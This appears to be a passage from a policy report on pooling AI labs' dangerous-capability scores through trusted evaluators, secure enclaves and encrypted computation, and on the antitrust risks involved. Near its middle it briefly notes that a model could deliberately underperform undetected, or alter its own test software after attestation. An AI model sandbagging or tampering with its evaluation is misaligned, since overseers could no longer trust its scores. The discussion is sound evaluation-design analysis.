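The last rule was new. Earlier agreements had obliged METR to submit some of its reports to companies for approval.

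METR's role was similar to that of the ideal trusted party in the security proofs. Four competitors accepted this arrangement without any cryptography. If each had also given METR a score on the same test, METR could have worked out the median by hand.

Publishing that median would have been harder. With four companies, the median is either one company's exact score or the average of two, and under the pilot's rules the companies concerned could presumably have refused to disclose it. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and anonymity would have given little protection with only four companies to choose from.

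Any company could also leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved some of its non-public information for the report. With a pooled figure, this option would let a lab hide a bad score. Suppose lab E withdrew after reading in its private report that it had scored 733. The number of labs above the danger threshold of 600 would fall from two to one, and readers who did not know that E had joined would have no reason to doubt the figure. To prevent this, the labs could commit to publication before anyone learned a score. If they insisted on being able to withdraw, they could at least publish how many labs had started and how many had finished.

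METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability". It mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but it can study an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. A median or count computed by a fixed formula would be less open to this kind of pressure, since nobody would have to decide how to word the result.

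### Redactions on competitive grounds

METR's next exercise, from August to October 2026, examined a single company, Anthropic, in more depth. According to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic shared data on how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, and let METR interview staff.

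Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which led to the heavy redactions mentioned earlier. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The arrangement did leave METR free to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report before writing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

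Outsiders cannot check such judgements. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment, and Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, called the missing information "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He argued that a reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

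Secure computation would have helped little in this dispute. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers had to weigh them, which a protocol for finding the median of five numbers cannot do. Such a protocol could help with the benchmark scores, but those were only a small part of what Anthropic showed METR.

Anthropic was expanding its work with trusted evaluators before METR published the assessment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive.

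An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets needs very good security. METR (2026) sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR reported two incidents it considered near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case.

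With an encrypted median, no single organization would hold all five scores. But attackers would still have plenty of reasons to target METR if the labs kept giving it everything else.

### How an enclave can stand in for a trusted party

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the labs can use an enclave to send their secrets to a machine instead of an organisation.

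The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a fresh key, which it uses to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory and destroys when the enclave stops. A cloud company that opened up its own machine and read the enclave's memory would find only ciphertext.

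Encrypted memory is not enough, because the program inside the enclave can read the data and might send it to somebody. The labs need to know which program is running. The chip therefore provides an *attestation*, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. As each layer of software starts, from the firmware up to the application, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Before a lab sends any data, it makes three checks:

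- The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
- The statement contains a random number that the lab has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old statement as new.
- The fingerprints match those of the software the lab expects.

The statement also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. The lab uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so its data can only go to the enclave it has just checked.

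A matching fingerprint is only useful if the lab knows what the software does. Ideally, the source code is public and has a *reproducible build*, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets an identical file with the same fingerprint. The software must also have no back doors. If the enclave allowed remote logins, an administrator could wait for the labs to finish their checks and then change the program.

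Trask and colleagues give the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with an open-source program that accepts two balances, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the fingerprint, then upload their balances. This achieves the same result as MPC without any of the protocols described earlier.

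Five labs could do the same with a program that reads five scores, sorts them, outputs the third and shuts down. If somebody changed "third" to "fifth" to learn the top score, the program's fingerprint would change and the labs would refuse to send their data. The computation would take a fraction of a second because the program works on unencrypted numbers inside the enclave.

The enclave gives the same answer as an MPC protocol, so the published 520 is still C's exact score, and the enclave still accepts D's false 384. But the labs now have to trust the chip manufacturer and the cloud company not to conspire against them, instead of relying on a limit to how many participants conspire.

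### The 2024 rehearsal

The first test of this approach between an AI developer and an evaluator protected no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an H100, Nvidia's first graphics processor with enclave features.

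Each side also uploaded a *mock* version of its secret, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could use the two mocks to write and try out the test code without seeing the real model or questions. The enclave fetched the real files only after both organisations had reviewed and signed the code. It then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what the computer should do. Participants also found that the process showed them a lot of technical detail, and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon browsers show for secure websites.

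Five labs would find it easier to agree on a median program, because it is short enough for an engineer at each lab to read in a few minutes. But the rehearsal used GPT-2, whose design is public, so it did not involve code that a developer wants to hide.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In 2026, Google put a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare the purpose to keeping exam questions from a student before the exam. If Google could see an evaluator's questions, they might end up in a later model's training data and make that model's score too high. The evaluators could avoid this by running the model themselves, but then Google would have to give them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

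The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and the test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both request an attestation and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions.
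5. Both upload their real files and code to the enclave. They can black out secret passages in the code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The blacked-out passages make this program harder for an evaluator to approve than the one in the millionaires' example, which both sides could read in full. Hidden code might copy the evaluator's questions and send them to Google. Trask and colleagues' solution relies on even secret code being made of simple, publicly known operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. The system checks that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn how Google combines the operations, but knows that no combination of them can leak the questions.

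Two evaluators used the system. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini with questions from a reserve set that no model had processed. The questions came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

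AVERI's staff decrypted and graded Gemini's answers, so they knew how well the model had done. If rival labs pooled their scores to compute a statistic, each lab's score should stay secret from everyone else, including the evaluator.

### What the evaluators still had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues admit three gaps between their design and what they ran.

Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary operations as well as publicly known ones. Replacing the proprietary operations would have taken too much engineering work, so some of the code could not go through inspection or the approved list. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.

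Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open, outside experts have validated the build process, and Google publishes the expected fingerprints. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but could not independently confirm that this version came from the public source code.

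Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not conspire. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model being tested, so AVERI had to trust it on some points where the enclave was meant to make trust unnecessary. The pilot still gave AVERI more protection than sending its questions to Google in plain text, which is how outsiders normally test a closed model.

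The hardware also has weaknesses. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by disturbing a chip until it made revealing errors, and by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine. Anybody who extracted the secret numbers inside the chip could sign a false attestation for software that was not running. The chip's lowest layers of software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturer about them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against a particular customer.

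Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many processors. Trask and colleagues warn in their account of the 2024 test that the timing of messages between those processors could leak information about the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators study a model's internal computations inside an enclave, and says the underlying hardware is ready for use. The software that would let evaluators take measurements without copying the weights still needs to be built and tested.

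### From attested tests to a pooled figure

Enclaves could supply what the median protocols lack, which is evidence that a score came from the agreed test. A scheme for the five labs might work like this:

1. The labs and an evaluator agree on a test program, including the tools, the token budget and the scoring. They publish its fingerprint.
2. Each lab loads its model into an enclave that runs this program. The evaluator sends the secret questions to the enclave in encrypted form.
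3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record of the score, the date, the program's fingerprint and the model's fingerprint. Only the lab can read the score.
4. The labs enter their signed scores into an MPC protocol, which checks the signatures and reveals only the pooled figure.

D could no longer score 384 by cutting the token budget, because the budget is part of the program and changing it would change the fingerprint. No outside evaluator would learn that D had scored 610. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, say the test would take less than 5% more computing than an ordinary one. Proving the whole run cryptographically would add far more.

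A sixth enclave could combine the five scores, but MPC is safer for this step. An attacker who broke that enclave could see every score. With MPC, an attacker who broke one lab's test enclave could see or falsify only that lab's score.

The labs might struggle to agree on who should keep the machines. If lab D tests its model on its own premises, it has physical access to the enclave and a reason to attack it, since a stolen signing key would let D sign any score it liked. If somebody else keeps the machine, D risks the theft of its weights, which are worth far more than the score. Google kept Gemini on its own cloud. As a compromise, an evaluator could install a sealed machine at each lab and inspect it after the test.

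Scoring would have to be automatic, because a person who graded the answers, as AVERI's staff did, would learn roughly how the model had scored. For tests of AI agents, the simulated network and other tools would also have to run inside the enclave, or on other machines with their own attestations. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models with advanced hacking skills, because the enclave would halt if a model altered its own test software. The checks described above would not be enough for that, because the fingerprints record what the enclave loaded. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an administrator with a login could change the code after the enclave had signed the fingerprints, and a model that found a similar opening might do the same.

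D could still load a weakened copy of its model, but the signed record would contain that copy's fingerprint, which an auditor could later compare with the fingerprint of the model that D released or used internally. An enclave would not reveal that a model had deliberately underperformed.

### How many labs would take part

So far, every enclave test has paired one developer with one evaluator. OpenMined's history of its work includes projects with Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no statistic pooled across AI developers. If rivals did decide to compute one, three existing or planned groups suggest how many would take part:

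| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| METR's pilot, February to March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 4 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | 6 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the standards authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in July, when he called for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. The authority is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would reportedly set standards for testing models,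 reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

A pooled median needs common testing standards most, so this body would be well suited to running one. If it tested the models itself, as Hassabis proposed, it would see every score and could publish the median without encryption. It would still have to win over developers outside the founding group. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, who accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

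In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the six companies in the table had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Secure computation would be useful only if they hired several auditors, so that no single auditor saw all six scores.

Nvidia, one of the group of six, made the graphics processors in both pilots. This complicates any scheme based on enclaves, because the other five would have to trust a chip manufacturer that is also submitting a score. The labs could still run the final median program without Nvidia's hardware, because an ordinary Intel or AMD processor can sort six numbers.

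All of these companies are American, so a median from even the largest group would provide no information about Chinese models. The groups also overlap, so if more than one published a median, readers could compare the figures and learn about individual scores, as they could when a lab left the pool.

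## What competition law shows about pooled figures

AI developers that published a pooled score would be competitors exchanging information, which can be illegal in the United States even if they agree on nothing else. Encryption offers little defence, because competition authorities care about what rivals can learn from the published figure, and that figure is the same whether a secure protocol or a trusted party computes it.

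### How an exchange of figures can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as illegal *per se*, meaning they accept no justification for it. They judge most exchanges of information under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

An information exchange can do harm even without an agreement on prices. Suppose four sellers receive regular reports on each other's prices. Each knows that if it cut its price, the others would see the cut and match it, so it would win few new customers. All four may therefore keep their prices high.

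The Justice Department applied this reasoning in February 2026 to a lawsuit against four producers of frozen potato products. According to McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* (2026), the plaintiffs say that the producers sent weekly sales figures to an analytics platform, which returned reports comparing each producer with the other three. The department told the court that it "makes no difference" whether rivals exchange data directly or through an intermediary. It argued that a company that supplies data expecting to get some back is already acting in concert with the others. It added that such exchanges "are not presumed lawful", even when the data is aggregated, anonymous and old. These were the department's arguments, not a court ruling.

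On this view, labs that joined a pooled test would clearly be acting together and would have to defend the scheme by its effect on competition.

### The safety zone of 1996

Companies used to have a simple test for such exchanges. In 1996 the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys of health care prices and wages. They promised not to challenge a survey, "absent extraordinary circumstances", if it met these conditions:

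- A third party managed it, such as a government agency, a university or a trade association.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
- No provider's data made up more than 25% of a statistic by weight.
- Nobody who received the results could identify a particular provider's prices or pay.

The agencies wanted to prevent rivals from using surveys to coordinate. A survey outside the zone could still be legal if its benefits outweighed its harm to competition, but the agencies warned that they would very likely object to exchanges of *future* prices.

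Companies in many other industries came to rely on the same conditions. On 3 February 2023, the Justice Department announced that it was withdrawing them. An official said that companies now had tools to de-anonymise data and work out their rivals' pricing strategies, according to Hunton's *DOJ Withdraws Policy Statements Including Guidance on Information Sharing Among Competitors*.

No equally clear test has replaced the safety zone. *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage* (Danks, O'Toole and Stephen, 2026) reports that the two agencies asked for public comments on new guidance in February 2026 but had not issued it by July. McDermott says the 1996 conditions are still informative, although meeting them no longer protects anyone.

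### The old conditions with three, four or six labs

The planned standards body would have three founding members, METR's pilot had four companies, and six agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. If each group published an exact median, with every lab counting equally, it would compare with the old conditions as follows:

| Condition | Three labs | Four labs | Six labs |
|---|---|---|---|
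| Third-party manager | Passes if an outsider runs it | Passes if an outsider runs it | Passes if an outsider runs it |
| Data over three months old | Passes if the labs wait | Passes if the labs wait | Passes if the labs wait |
| At least five contributors | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| None above 25% of the weight | Fails (33%) | Just passes (25%) | Passes (17%) |
| No identifiable contributor | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful |

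Labs that ran a protocol among themselves would have no third-party manager. They could easily appoint one, since a regulator or auditor could organise the test and publish the result without seeing any scores. The 1996 statement also accepted trade associations as managers, so the standards body might qualify.

Waiting three months would be a bigger drawback, because pooling is most useful for unreleased models. Three months after a test, some of those models would probably be on sale, and outsiders could test them.

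The weight condition is hard to apply to a median. If six labs each contribute a sixth of the data and publish the lower of the two middle scores, the result comes entirely from one lab. A strict reading would put that lab's weight at 100%, however many others took part. Readers who knew the labs' usual ranking might also identify that lab, so it is doubtful that the last condition would be met. Averaging the two middle scores would help, but each of those two labs would still account for half of the result.

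Six labs could come much closer to the old standard by waiting three months after the test and then publishing the number of models above a danger threshold. Three or four labs would fall short of the standard's minimum of five labs, whatever they published.

### Chicken, pork and turkey

The best recent evidence of what enforcers will accept is the case against Agri Stats, a company that compiles reports for meat processors. The Justice Department and several states sued it in 2023, saying the exchange of information was itself illegal. They did not have to show that the processors had agreed to fix prices.

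Danks and colleagues describe allegations that the largest American chicken, pork and turkey processors sent Agri Stats weekly data straight from their internal accounts, including prices, costs, production and wages. Agri Stats standardized the data and sent back reports ranking each processor against its competitors. Only processors that contributed data could get the reports, so the supermarkets and restaurants that bought the meat could not see them. Processors allegedly looked for products they were selling below the industry average price and raised those prices, sometimes on the advice of Agri Stats' account managers.

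The reports did not name the companies. But according to the complaint, they were so detailed that processors routinely worked out which plants, prices and production plans belonged to which competitor, and Agri Stats knew this and did nothing to stop it.

Agri Stats settled on 7 May 2026, shortly before the trial. Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) calls the settlement the clearest statement so far of what enforcers consider permissible benchmarking. Together with the account by Danks and colleagues, it gives these main terms:

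- Agri Stats must stop publishing its sales reports.
- Each statistic must combine data from at least three contributors, with none supplying more than 70%.
- The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for some data on production decisions.
- Agri Stats must remove lists of participants and any fields that could indirectly identify a company or plant. It must not link data across reports in ways that could reveal a single plant's figures.
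- It must sell its remaining reports to any interested American buyer on fair terms, including buyers who contribute no data.
- An outside monitor will check that it complies.

These terms bind only Agri Stats, but their numerical limits are much looser than the 1996 limits. Three labs with equal weights would meet both the minimum of three contributors and the 70% cap. An exact median would still be a poor fit, because the settlement also requires Agri Stats to prevent the exchange of any individual competitor's actual data, and the median of three scores is one competitor's actual score.

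A lab scheme would offer wider access, since anyone could read the published figure. The Justice Department let an Agri Stats subsidiary continue its price reports partly because they were available to everyone. The labs would still have some advantage over other readers, because each could compare the median with its own score.

Secure computation would have kept Agri Stats from seeing the processors' accounts, which could have reduced the risk of account managers passing on figures. It would not have prevented the larger alleged harm, because the processors learned about each other from the finished reports.

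### Shared data that comes with a recommendation

In 2024 the Justice Department and ten states sued RealPage, which sells software to landlords. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage private details of their leases, which it used to recommend rents to competing landlords. Danks and colleagues consider this much closer to traditional price-fixing than the Agri Stats case, because the landlords allegedly knew that their competitors were using the same algorithm.

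The settlement, reached in November 2025, bars RealPage from using competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. It also may not help landlords exchange competitors' data through its advisers or user meetings.

AI labs could run into a similar problem if they agreed on a common response to their pooled figure. Each lab can learn something about the industry from a median of 520 and decide for itself what to do. If the labs also agreed to all delay their next models once the median passed 600, the figure would become part of an agreement to limit competition.

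### Are safety scores like prices?

A capability score differs from a price in ways that help the labs' case under competition law. A company can match a rival's price within minutes, but it may need months to match a rival's score. The score also isn't an amount that customers pay or workers earn. A published figure could help customers and regulators judge how dangerous the industry's models have become.

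But companies compete on more than price. The Justice Department once challenged a group of actuarial consulting firms for exchanging information about how their contracts limited their liability to clients. AI labs compete heavily on how capable their models are, and rivals can partly infer a model's capability from its score on dangerous tasks, sometimes before its release.

In *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz asks for new safe harbours that would cover AI benchmarking and evaluation, but says that sharing future "innovation plans" should remain highly suspect. An evaluation of an unreleased model could fall into either category.

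The danger to competition is partly the opposite of the danger to safety. Safety researchers worry that lab A will cut corners when it learns that it is behind. A competition lawyer would worry more that lab E may feel less pressure to improve its products once it learns that it is ahead of at least three rivals. E would usually learn less about its lead from a band or a count.

The labs might not be able to defend such harm by pointing to the safety benefits. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, one contributor argues that a 1978 Supreme Court decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against that harm. In that case, professional engineers had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban on grounds of public safety, but the Court rejected their defence. Labs would have a stronger defence if they could show that a common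 test improved competition, for example by helping customers compare products.

This uncertainty may already have limited joint testing. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, and suggests that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased ones.

### The request for a waiver

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Anthropic had asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and said that some of this coordination would need government support. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs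 Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Trump administration later called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

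Asking for permission also created a legal risk. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's call for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew coordination was legally risky. They also cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's statement, two days after Amodei's essay, that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

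That lawsuit is about the pace of development, and a pooled median would not require any lab to slow down. But if labs discussed the median and their release schedules in the same meetings, the two would be harder to separate.

### Routes that already exist

The labs may not need a waiver to pool scores. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed also opposed an exemption, though many wanted clearer guidance. One suggested working through a standards organisation. Another warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition.

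Several experts recommended a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently expects to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. A pooled score would suit this procedure because the labs could submit the exact test, formula, publication date and list of participants. But a favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

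The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection against private lawsuits. Courts must judge the ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. A joint testing programme might qualify, but the labs would need legal advice on whether publishing a pooled score counted as part of the research.

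The agencies could settle some of these questions in their new guidance. The Mercatus Center has asked them to cover both safety testing and information-sharing through privacy-enhancing technologies, which include secure computation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the labs already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum to help detect attempts to copy their models.

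### The European Union

European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive information can count as a concerted practice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, sharing aggregated data is less risky if recipients would struggle to recognise any one company's figures, and exchanges among a few large companies are riskier.

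Exchanging information can break EU competition law even if the information doesn't include prices. In 1992 the European Commission banned an exchange that let tractor makers in Britain see each other's sales and market shares. Four companies had about four-fifths of the sales in that market. The EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998.

Labs could not ask the European Commission for the kind of waiver that Amodei wants from the US government. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out, and companies must now judge for themselves whether their cooperation is legal. The Commission has since created only one informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability.
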